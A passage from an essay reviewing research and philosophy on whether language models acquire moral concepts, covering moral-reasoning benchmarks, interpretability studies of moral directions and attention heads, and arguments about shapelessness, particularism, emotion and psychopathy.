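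The points that only one side made give some support to the second explanation. Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 that appeared only in models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in philosophers', and they present this 2.26 to 1 ratio as a sign of how much models can add. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and another 829 concerned humility about what one knows, all of which are good habits in any essay. The totals for consequences, duties, rights and the obligations of particular roles are much closer, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. The philosophers also more often named effects specific to the case, such as damage to somebody's career.

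Zhu and Lazar have a better argument about the low essay scores. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke this rule, often because they combined several demands or required a particular way of making the point. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%. Looser criteria are easier for anyone to meet, and relying on language models to decide which ones to loosen is a weakness. Still, the low scores were at least partly due to how the philosophers wrote their rubrics.

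Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the benchmark has no human essays to compare with the models', so a score of 60% could be better or worse than a person's. A philosopher graded on a colleague's rubric might well get 70%.

### Irrelevant details and stated reasons

A model can list the right considerations and still let something else affect its judgment. To test for this, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, morally irrelevant stories before moral questions. Some stories were pleasant (a picnic, for example), some neutral (getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). The model then had to choose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers gave the options in both orders and averaged the results to guard against a preference for the first option, which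 GPT-4 showed with Julius and the pears.

Their measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two actions:

P(follows the rule) ÷ [P(follows the rule) + P(breaks the rule)]

If a model gives helping a probability of 0.6 and ignoring a probability of 0.2, the measure is helping's share of the combined probability, 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The unpleasant stories lowered this measure by more than 30% on average for Llama-3.2-3B, even when the right choice was obvious.

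That figure overstates the effect of unpleasantness. Llama-3.2-3B also did worse after pleasant and neutral stories, so any story before the question seems to have confused it. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, the largest average drop for any model in these clear cases was roughly 10%. The stories also affected GPT-4.1, by far the most capable model they tested, less consistently. They had no significant effect on how it judged other people's actions, but unpleasant ones made it somewhat less likely to choose the right action itself when the choice was obvious.

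People can be influenced in the same way. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, although critics dispute some of this research. If such lapses meant that a model lacked moral concepts, people would lack them too. A model that abandoned an accident victim because of a bad smell would be alarming, but it could still have the concept of a duty to help.

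Fables offer another way to separate the point of a case from its details. Zhu and Lazar mention a benchmark by Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) that uses fables to assess abstract moral reasoning. Fables suit this purpose because their characters are often animals, so a reader has to recognize, for example, that the fox represents a flatterer. But Aesop's fables usually come with the moral attached, and a model's training data probably includes each one many times. A model may have memorized the correct answer about a famous fable, so fables that are new, or altered so that the old moral no longer fits, would be more informative.

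Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined the reasons models give for their choices. They presented 13 models with six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's dilemma about stealing a drug, and had a language model assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

| Stage | Models' answers | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (punishment, self-interest, others' approval) | 4% | 30% |
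| 4 (law and order) | 10% | 50% |
| 5 and 6 (agreed or universal principles) | 86% | 20% |

Even the smallest model's answers mostly appealed to high principle. Kohlberg's sixth stage alone accounts for 31% of the models' answers, though hardly anyone in his own study reached it. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to talk like moral philosophers without developing as people do, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They are probably right that models have learned to talk this way, because human raters reward answers that mention dignity and rights. Kohlberg's method also measures what someone can say, which is what a language model is best at.

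Kasat and colleagues also report that some models justified their choices with stage 5 or 6 arguments but chose actions that fit stage 3 or 4. This supposed mismatch is hard to interpret because people can defend either choice at any stage. One person may refuse to steal the drug for fear of prison, and another because she thinks everyone's property deserves respect. Across all the models, choices and reasons also agreed fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest models with special training in reasoning showed the smallest mismatch.

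A better test of a model's stated reason would be to change the fact it cites and see whether the verdict changes. If the stated reason for judging that the pupil acted wrongly is that the classmate lost credit, researchers could change the story so that the classmate gets full credit. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on the stated reason.

### Moral directions inside a model

Researchers who look for moral concepts inside a model usually take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which is associated with Jonathan Haidt. The theory holds that moral judgment draws on several separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. These categories are broad, and fairness, for example, could cover theft, cheating and taking credit for someone else's work.

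A concept can show up in a network as a direction, a pattern of differences between vectors. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, whose team includes Dehghani, looked for one direction per foundation in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They recorded a model's activity on short cases of, say, harm to others, and subtracted its average activity on other cases:

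direction for care = average over care cases − average over other cases

If each vector had two numbers instead of thousands, subtracting an average of (3, 2) from an average of (5, 2) would give the direction (2, 0). Cases that concern care would tend to have a higher first number. Yu and colleagues also included breaches of convention as a control, following Turiel's distinction between moral breaches, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school.

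They found that Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction. They also tried steering, which means adding multiples of a direction to a model's activity while it answers questions. The answers shifted predictably towards the matching moral concern. Like patching, steering gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it can't show that the care direction represents only care, because adding a direction for suffering in general could have a similar effect.

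Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how such directions combine. He trained a probe for each of six foundations on small models that had only been pretrained. Each probe learned to tell sentences about its foundation from similar neutral ones, and its trained weights give a direction. He then trained more probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony.

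If the model builds the dilemma out of the two concerns, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane that contains their directions. Take a simplified example with three numbers:

- care: (1, 0, 0)
- authority: (0, 1, 0)
- the nurse's dilemma: (0.4, 0.3, 0.87)

A quarter of the dilemma's direction lies in the plane of the care and authority directions (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25). In the real models, this share was 2.7 times as large for the right pair of foundations as for a mismatched pair. Dilemmas with a foundation in common were also more alike than dilemmas with none in common.

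This is modest evidence that the models represent a complicated case partly through simpler moral categories. Most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane, and Reblitz-Richardson takes this remainder to represent the conflict itself. The remainder could just as well reflect other things the dilemma texts had in common. A language model wrote all the sentences, and each foundation's probe had to fit 2,049 numbers to only 64 examples.

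A further problem with comparing moral sentences with neutral ones is that they differ in more than moral content. A sentence about stealing medicine also invites a judgment of someone's conduct, and in some studies the prompt contains the word "morally" as well. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of moral content, judging conduct and the word "morally". They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In some pairs one version was morally worse, and in others it was ruder, more imprudent, uglier or less well supported by evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

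In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues had already found ten attention heads that strongly affected moral answers. They then measured what share of the total effect of all heads came from these ten. If the ten were specifically moral, their share should be larger when the difference between the phrases is moral. But when the prompt ended in "morally", their share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about manners, prudence, taste or evidence. Without that ending, it was about a tenth smaller for moral pairs. The heads did much the same when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question.

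These heads affect the models' moral judgments even though they are not specific to morality. On a separate set of everyday scenarios, switching them off removed 37% to 39% of the difference between how the models treated acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. Liga and colleagues also found that internal features that had seemed to respond to moral content responded mostly to the word "morally".

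The models could still tell moral matters from other ones. After five example sentences, they completed phrases such as "is a matter of" with the right kind of standard 81% to 92% of the time. In most of the eight models that Liga and colleagues tested for this, removing the information about the kind of standard weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less. So the models seem to have a general mechanism for judging better and worse. They seem to represent separately which standard applies, and this information affects the verdict only slightly.

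The models could have moral concepts despite this arrangement. Some psychologists think people also judge morals and manners with one general capacity, and a child who did so could still know that a teacher can permit pyjamas but not hitting. However, the result means that researchers should not call a component moral just because it responds differently to theft and to a neutral sentence. Reblitz-Richardson's directions are open to this doubt. He compared them with a set of non-moral concepts, but he admits that they might reflect emotional content. Yu and colleagues controlled for social norms, so their directions are less open to this doubt.

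None of these studies examined a thick concept such as theft in enough detail to show whether a model represents its parts. A direction for fairness could separate most thefts from most gifts without representing who owned the thing, who took it and who gave permission. Researchers could test for those roles with the patching method that Yang and colleagues used on A-B-A puzzles. They would give a model two nearly identical stories, one in which the truck belongs to the girl and one in which it belongs to the boy, and copy activity from the second to the first. If the model then treated the girl as the thief, it would have represented ownership as a role.

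### Do good answers show competence?

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight colleagues, including Joshua May, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Two models might both call the pupil's conduct unfair, the first because the classmate lost the credit and the second because "copied" usually appears near words of disapproval. Only the second would also call it unfair for a pupil to copy a poem onto a birthday card at the poet's request.

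According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where May works, he and his colleagues consider proof of competence the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale, for instance if hospitals let it help allocate organs. But they argue that competence is hard to test because a moral decision depends on many considerations at once, including non-moral ones, and because a model used around the world has users with different moral views. Haas and colleagues propose combining adversarial tests, which are designed to make the model fail, with tests for positive signs of competence.

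Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a similar complaint in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers and argue that researchers mostly check whether a model agrees with people about carefully prepared scenarios. Kilov, Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues also object to relying too heavily on ready-made cases. Whoever writes such a case has already chosen which facts to include, and most of them will be relevant. This resembles the hand-encoding objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine. In ordinary life, people have to notice moral problems for themselves, as when a teacher has to pick out the copied idea from among spelling mistakes and other everyday problems.

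Lazar, who also co-wrote the reanalysis of MoReBench, criticises both the tests and the pessimism they have produced. In reply to the sceptics, Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. They think their findings are good evidence that models have the first two abilities, some evidence for the third and only partial evidence for the fourth. They also argue that, in several papers, researchers have blamed models for faults in the tests.

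This answers the claim that experiments have shown models to be bad at moral reasoning, but it doesn't refute Haas and colleagues' main point. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail when it has to notice for itself what matters. They also say their results don't settle whether a model judges for the right sort of reasons. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Zhu and Lazar mostly defend the models' performance, while Haas and colleagues ask what produces it.

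Some experiments bear on what produces a model's moral judgments. Shaw and colleagues tested whether a judgment stayed the same when they changed an irrelevant detail, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether it changed when they altered a relevant one, the reason for killing a bear. A competent judge should pass both kinds of test across many cases. Small models clearly fail the first kind at times, and GPT-4.1 does better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes such failures as evidence against attributing robust moral competence to current models, which is fair if "robust" means reliable under pressure. The review also describes a stronger sense of competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack. Whether having a moral concept requires any of these is a separate question.

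The evidence suggests that large models have partly acquired moral concepts. They can usually identify what matters in a new dilemma, and even small models can tell a moral fault from bad manners. It is much less clear how well they would apply their concepts in a situation that nobody had prepared for them.

### Learning from the company that words keep

If models have moral concepts to some degree, most of the concepts' content probably comes from pretraining. Yu and colleagues found the foundations already separated in models that had only been pretrained, and later training selectively changed how they were arranged. Reblitz-Richardson found that the relations between his directions settled early in pretraining, before the probes reached their full accuracy. These findings show when the learning happened, but not how. A model could learn to place shoplifting near bicycle theft by matching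 relations, or because people write about both in similar words.

Distributional semantics is the idea that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. Liu, Jiang and colleagues think that models that learn this way face a "pragmatic dilemma" in morality. Pragmatics is the study of what people mean in a situation beyond the literal meaning of their words. Two situations can involve the same moral issue even when their descriptions share almost no words. One dataset they used labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as subversion of authority. A model that groups texts by their words would not obviously put these together.

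Liu and colleagues compared how well BERT, a small language model, learned moral foundation labels and how well it learned whether a film review is favourable. With more training examples, up to 210,000, its accuracy on new reviews came close to perfect. Extra examples did not improve its accuracy on moral foundations with one dataset and improved it slightly with another. BERT learned some of the moral training examples almost perfectly, so it had the capacity for the task, but it did not extend what it had learned to new cases.

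They also examined how two larger models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights, generalise after extra training on moral judgments. For each new case, they gave every training case in a random sample a score:

score = similarity of the model's activity on the two cases × how well the model had learned the training case

A training case with a similarity of 0.8 that the model had learned with a probability of 0.9 would score 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). If the model judges new cases by their resemblance to old ones, it should favour the answers from the high-scoring half of the sample. It favoured those answers for 91% to almost 100% of new cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model generalises well only when its training included highly similar cases.

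The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A network calculates its answer from its internal activity, so cases that produce similar activity will nearly always get similar answers. This would also be true of a network that grouped cases by who took what from whom, and presumably of the Atari program that grouped screens by their expected scores. The important question is whether the similarity inside the network follows words or relations. Liu and colleagues checked whether the high-scoring training cases shared the new case's moral foundation. But for film reviews, which the model handles well, only about half of the high-scoring cases had the same label as the new one, no better than chance with two labels. A low figure on this check is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can generalise.

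The labels may also be part of the problem. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party looks at least as much like a failure of care as a challenge to authority. If people apply the labels inconsistently, no learner could predict them perfectly, however many examples it was given.

Some of the same researchers later reported a way around the dilemma. In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on explanations that spell out each step from a situation to a verdict. The steps are to name the action, predict its consequences, connect those to a moral foundation, and consider whether the speaker approves. In one comparison, a Llama model with 3 billion weights had to decide whether a reply in a conversation was morally acceptable, unacceptable or neither. It was right 25% of the time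 after training on verdicts alone, 67% after ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 77% after the new explanations. Guessing would give 33%, so something had gone wrong in the verdict-only training, and the gain from 67% to 77% is the fairer measure of the method.

The gain suggests that the dilemma is not a fixed limit on language models, but it is less clear that the model learned more about morality. A larger model, DeepSeek, wrote the explanations, yet it agreed with the human labels only 47% of the time when asked for verdicts directly. The small model scored 30 points higher, probably because DeepSeek was given the correct verdict before writing each explanation. Some of what the small model learned must have been the labellers' habits, such as when they chose "neither". The test conversations also came from the same collection as the training ones, as with Delphi.

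### Teaching a model a new moral concept

None of these experiments gives a model a few examples of a moral concept it lacks and then tests it on cases that resemble those examples only in their relations. Such a test is harder to design for a language model than for a child, because any large model's training data includes thousands of accounts of conflicts of interest, a concept a child may not know. Researchers would need a concept that people rarely discuss.

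Researchers could test a model on a moral concept that has no common English word, such as letting someone keep preparing for something you have already decided will not happen. Most people would recognise this as a minor wrong. Researchers could invent a word for it and give two examples: a manager who has filled a job but lets the remaining applicants prepare for their interviews, and a girl who has cancelled her party but lets a friend keep baking for it. The test cases would include an editor who has decided to reject an article but lets its author keep revising it, which has the same structure in a different setting. They would also include a manager who fills a job and immediately tells the other applicants, which looks like the first example but lacks the wrong.

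To find out whether comparing the examples helped, researchers would need other groups of models that saw only one example or only a definition. To check whether a model keeps the concept, they would have to train it on the examples and test it later without them in its prompt. If models then recognised the editor's conduct more often after comparing two cases than after reading the definition, they would have acquired something by analogy. They would still have built the new concept from ones they already had, such as deceiving people and wasting their time, as a child would.

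## Do moral concepts need more than examples?

Some philosophers think that examples alone could never give a learner a moral concept, no matter how many it saw or how well it compared them. They disagree about whether the learner would lack the ability to classify new cases, to understand why the cases belong together, or to be moved by the reasons it understands. A learner can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a burglar may steal even though he knows that he is stealing and understands why people object to it.

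### Is there a pattern to find?

People call very different acts cruel, such as pulling the wings off a fly, inviting a lonely classmate to a party that doesn't exist, or keeping a frightened patient waiting for fun. Yet a surgeon who cuts a patient open is not being cruel. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell suggested that cruel acts may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without evaluative words, an idea philosophers call shapelessness. If so, an outsider with a long list of cruel acts, described without evaluative words, could not identify new ones without first understanding the evaluative outlook of the people who use the word "cruel".

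McDowell's target was the view that a thick concept is just a description with an attitude added. If that were right, as Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains, a person could master the descriptive part without making any evaluation. McDowell was not writing about machines, but one can extend his suggestion to them:

1. Cruel acts share no pattern that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms.
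2. A learner who has only non-evaluative descriptions needs such a pattern to recognise new cases.
3. A machine has only non-evaluative descriptions.

If all three premises are true, a machine can't reliably classify new acts as cruel or not.

The first premise has surprisingly little support. According to Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against shapelessness, and nobody else has argued for it directly. Roberts's *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible has to accept shapelessness, but that gives a reason to accept it only to people who already hold that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) also distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the premise. On the weak reading, the meaning of "cruel" includes no such pattern,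 but someone could still discover one by studying cruel acts, much as chemists discovered what all samples of water share. Only the strong reading, on which there is no pattern to discover, is a problem for a machine that learns from examples.

Even strong shapelessness might not stop a machine from learning moral concepts. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects although physics has no category for them. Some have a wheel, some have a lever and some plug into the wall. People and image-recognition systems still learn to recognise them, because a pattern that can't be stated in the terms of physics may be easy to find in terms of shape and use. Väyrynen notes that many non-evaluative terms, possibly including "pain" and "belief", are shapeless in the same sense. If so, shapelessness alone is no reason to expect machines to have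 special trouble with morality.

### The pattern reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against the first premise in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin by noting that descriptive information changes people's moral judgments. Suppose we hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she did wrong. We change our minds when we hear that she broke it to save a life, then return to our first view when we hear that many more people died as a result. They then argue that people master moral words from a finite number of examples and apply them to cases they have never met. Nobody could do this if the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, because there would be nothing to apply to the next case. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

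Defenders of shapelessness agree that learners must pick up on some similarity, but they think it can be an evaluative one. On this view, a child brought up among people who condemn cruelty comes to see what is cruel about the fake invitation, and then sees the same thing in other acts. Jonathan Dancy gives a similar answer in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), arguing that learning moral concepts from instances does not require the sort of similarity his opponents have in mind. But this leaves open how a child first comes to see an evaluative similarity. Nate Jackson's *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* discusses the philosopher Brad Hooker's doubt that Dancy's view can explain moral education, a subject Dancy says little about.

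The word "funny" suggests how both sides could be partly right. Funny remarks may share nothing except that they tend to make people laugh. A child can learn the word from a finite number of jokes because she laughs at many of them herself. The pattern she learns includes her own response. Someone who never laughed would have to work out what makes other people laugh by studying the jokes and their listeners. He would probably need many more examples, but he might still succeed, since people's laughter depends on what they hear and what they are like. If cruelty works this way, a machine without the usual human responses would learn the concept more slowly than a child.

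The pattern could also be too complicated for anyone to put into words. Väyrynen notes that this would not make cruelty shapeless, because shapelessness means having no pattern at all. A person who learned the word "cruel" would have the pattern somewhere in her brain, and a large neural network might store it too.

### Is a language model an outsider?

McDowell's outsider hears about cruel acts only in plain descriptive words. A language model's training text contains the word "cruel" itself, along with "heartless", "spiteful" and "how could you?", in novels, apologies and court reports. The model therefore learns how insiders group acts and much of what they say to defend those groupings. The third premise is false of such a model, so the argument fails for it even if cruel acts are shapeless. The argument might still apply to a system that learned only from silent video.

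A language model may need only the insiders' evaluative vocabulary to classify cases, even if the words are just marks to it and it doesn't share their outlook. A child also begins with sounds she doesn't understand. The missing outlook is a more convincing objection to the claim that the model understands moral concepts. On McDowell's view, a person understands why cruel acts belong together by appreciating what is bad about them, while a model could get the right answers just by predicting what people would say. It would then share their mistakes. A model trained entirely on the writings of naval officers who considered flogging ordinary discipline might never call it cruel. Most of those officers' children may not have called it cruel either, although some people did eventually object to flogging.

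Researchers could test strong shapelessness by training a model on text without evaluative language, then giving it thousands of plainly described acts labelled A or B, where A stands for cruel. If it labelled new acts correctly, cruel acts would have a pattern that an outsider can find. Failure would prove less, since the model might only need more examples. Researchers would also find it hard to decide which words to remove. "Cruel" and "kind" would have to go, but "bully", "sneer" and "gift" are less clear.

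### Rules and judgment

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The first is that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment. They think moral judgment requires abilities such as moral imagination, seeing a fact as morally important, or having moral experiences that feel a certain way. Because they think robots cannot have these abilities, they conclude that robots cannot replicate human moral judgment.

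People often think that rules cannot capture moral judgment because the same fact can count differently in different cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at dinner but may be a reason not to make it at a funeral. Similarly, "lying is wrong" has no purpose in a card game where bluffing is part of the fun. Particularists such as Dancy conclude that moral judgment does not depend on principles. Their opponents reply that rules could describe how context changes what counts, as long as the number of relevant factors is finite. They also point out that people can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. So Purves and colleagues' premise is plausible but far from established.

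Even if this objection is true, it does not obviously exclude a machine that learns from cases. A neural network does follow rules of a sort, because it multiplies and adds numbers according to exact instructions. But these instructions contain nothing about lying or stealing, and the same ones could be used to recognise tin openers. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which nobody can read as a list of moral principles. The objection is much more damaging to a program such as MoralDM, which has hand-written rules about protected values.

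Churchland and Dancy use networks to explain how people manage without rules, and in *Rules* Churchland argues that a fixation on rules may misrepresent how people acquire and use moral virtues. If they are right, the fact that moral judgment can't be codified favours machine learning. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini doubts Dancy's suggestion. He thinks people express how two cases are alike with what he calls surveyable standards, which are short and simple enough to take in. Someone who says that taking credit is like taking a toy usually has to add "because both leave the owner without something", which is a partial rule.

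If Purves and colleagues replied that a trained network is a set of rules, since a person could do its arithmetic by hand, they would need a much stronger premise. They would have to claim that no calculation of any length could match human judgment, and the difficulty of listing the exceptions to "do not lie" is no evidence for that. Their objection therefore works against short lists of principles but needs further argument to work against learning. Of the abilities they mention, only having experiences with a certain feel is clearly one that learning to classify cases and give reasons might not provide.

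### Words that people still argue about

People also disagree about what moral words cover, which makes it hard to say what a machine should learn. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan describes three ways engineers could deal with this disagreement and finds a problem with each.

Engineers could give every moral term one exact meaning, but then a machine told never to use force first would leave a man standing on an unsafe bridge instead of pulling him off. Or they could let the machine interpret the terms for itself, but flexible terms are easy to abuse. Arvan imagines someone who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he did not kill him, he only failed to help. Finally, they could let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour, but then it would probably learn to behave as badly as people do, or worse. Arvan mentions a Microsoft chatbot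 that picked up racist abuse in less than a day.

Arvan also criticises tests that only count how often a machine agrees with people. GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from cases, matched the answers of five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 questions. Many of the questions were easy, such as whether the program should take control of a car when there is a bale of hay in the car's lane. And a machine that agreed with people 99% of the time could still do something monstrous in the remaining 1%. This is a good reason to be careful with such a machine, but not to deny that it has moral concepts, since people who have them also do monstrous things.

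His objection to learning from people is less convincing, because it treats what people do and what they say about it as the same kind of evidence. Thieves steal, but most people, including many thieves, call it stealing and disapprove of it. A learner with access to both kinds of evidence could learn that theft is common and also wrong. Olson and Forbus's program did this by storing the two kinds of evidence separately, but a chatbot that imitates its users isn't given that distinction.

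Arvan thinks people solve the problem by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating with one another over what a moral term should cover. He expects machines could do the same, perhaps more reliably than people. But if he is right about people, a collection of examples is always slightly out of date. When people first downloaded music illegally, no collection of earlier thefts could settle whether that was stealing. A model trained before the argument began would have had to extend the concept without knowing what people would decide. People faced the same difficulty, and some disputed cases may have no correct answer until people reach one.

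### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second objection applies however a machine was built. Even if it made exactly the decisions a good person would, they argue, it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins an army fighting a just war so that he can kill people of a certain ethnicity. He might kill only legitimate targets, but most of us would still be uneasy about sending him.

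This objection is about being moved by reasons, so it does not show that the machine lacks moral concepts. The racist soldier may know exactly which killings the laws of war permit. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives honest change only to keep his customers. He still has the concept of cheating, since he could hardly avoid cheating so carefully without it.

If a model changes its verdict on the copied idea when the classmate gets full credit, the loss of credit was its reason in the sense that it explains the verdict. Purves and colleagues think that acting for a reason also takes attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and that machines have none. If they are right about machines, even a model that always responded to the relevant facts would fall short in its motives, though not in its grasp of theft.

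Some philosophers would not separate moral judgment from motivation so sharply. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the point "where thought becomes practical". If judging that an act is wrong always includes some reluctance to do it, a machine that is never reluctant makes no moral judgments, however good its answers. A familiar counterexample is a severely depressed woman who knows she ought to visit a sick friend but feels no inclination to go. She still has the concept of duty, but she acquired it when such thoughts did move her, so the example doesn't show that someone who had never been moved could acquire it.

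### Feeling

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment is based on emotion. In the philosopher Jesse Prinz's version, thinking an act is wrong means having a lasting disposition to feel bad about it, such as feeling angry when someone else does it and guilty when one does it oneself. Someone without this disposition could still report what other people consider wrong, as an atheist can report what believers consider sinful. If Prinz is right and a language model has no feelings, it can report moral judgments but not make them.

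Psychopaths are an obvious test case because they feel little guilt or sympathy. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other men held in British secure hospitals. The other men distinguished moral offences from breaches of convention, as young children do, but the psychopaths treated the two alike. The psychopaths also mentioned harm to victims less often when explaining why an act was wrong. Prinz and others took this as evidence that people without the usual emotions do not fully grasp moral concepts.

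But Blair's psychopaths erred by saying that even the conventional offences would be wrong without a rule. This was unexpected, because people who felt nothing for victims might have been expected to say that hitting would be fine if the rules allowed it. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to seem reformed, since they were locked up and had something to gain from it. If so, their answers are weak evidence of which concepts they had.

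Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive by telling participants in advance how many of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so they could not simply condemn everything. The participants were 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he told the two kinds of act apart, although some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

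The later study is larger and better designed, and it suggests that people can classify moral offences without much of the usual feeling. It does not show that they could learn to do so without feeling. Psychopaths still have some moral emotion, though it is weak, and they grow up among people whose emotions are normal. They may learn to recognise moral offences mainly from what those people say, which would make them more like language models than most people are. Participants were also told that eight of the acts were moral offences, which makes the task easier than recognising such offences in everyday life.

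A sentimentalist can reply that psychopaths and models classify acts correctly but still lack the concept. This is consistent, but if having the concept makes no difference to which acts a learner recognises as wrong or what reasons it gives, then it affects only whether the learner is moved. To claim more, a sentimentalist would have to identify cases that feeling helps people to recognise. One test would be to teach prisoners the nameless wrong of letting someone prepare for a cancelled event, about which psychopaths would have heard little from other people. If prisoners with high psychopathy scores extended the concept to new cases as well as the others did, feeling would not be needed to extend it either.

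Language models don't need feelings to learn how emotions and moral judgments go together in text. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took short descriptions of disputed conduct and added an emotion. For example, they added "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7, and four people rated 100 of the situations. The table shows how much the added emotion changed the average rating for the most sensitive model, one of the least sensitive, and the people.

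| Rater | With a positive emotion | With a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that models respond to emotional words in a way that people do not. That is fair for the small model, but GPT-5.1's ratings moved about as little as the people's. The human figures are also fragile, because one of the four raters accounts for most of the rise with negative emotions. Without that rater, the rise would be about 0.04.

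A model can use the emotion of the person in a story as evidence about what that person did. The models rated conduct as more acceptable when the person felt remorse, even though remorse is a negative emotion, perhaps because people write more forgivingly about those who are sorry. The models seem to have learned something about how people judge remorse, but these shifts in their ratings can't show whether they feel anything themselves.

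### Being hurt, blamed and answered back

Children learn a lot about theft from quarrels. Another child takes a girl's truck, and she gets upset. A week later she grabs someone else's, and when her teacher tells her off, she protests that the boy wasn't using it. She has been a victim, a culprit and a party to an argument, while a language model has only read about people in these positions. One could argue that a learner who has never taken part in such quarrels will always miss part of the concept.

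Engineers could give a machine some of these experiences, but other experiences require it to have interests of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.

| The child's experience | What engineers could provide | What requires interests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hurts her | Resources that others can take, and a lower reward when they do | The loss is bad for the machine |
| Someone blames her | The ability to recognise blame, apologise, repair the damage and act differently next time | Guilt, and a wish to be on good terms again |
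| She argues and someone answers | Disputes with people or other machines, and a memory of how they ended | A complaint on its own behalf |

A lower reward is not enough to show that a machine has been harmed or wronged. In machine learning, reward is a number that training pushes upwards, and an engineer could reverse its sign so that the machine learned to seek the outcomes it had avoided, just as strongly. This does not prove that the machine has no interests, since people might have evolved to enjoy what now hurts them.

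Blame is easier to provide. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should try to build military robots that can interpret human blame and respond properly to it, because robots that have to tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, and people will need a way to correct them. Such a robot could learn from a rebuke which of its acts were wrong, and even why, without feeling guilty, just as a child who apologises only because her teacher is watching still learns something about the rule.

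Direct experience can't be necessary for learning every moral concept. Most adults know what blackmail is, though few have committed it or been its victims. Someone who thinks experience matters could reply that they understand blackmail by analogy with something that happened to them, such as a brother threatening to tell on them unless he got the last biscuit. A few such experiences could then serve as source cases for all other moral concepts, and a language model has had none of them.

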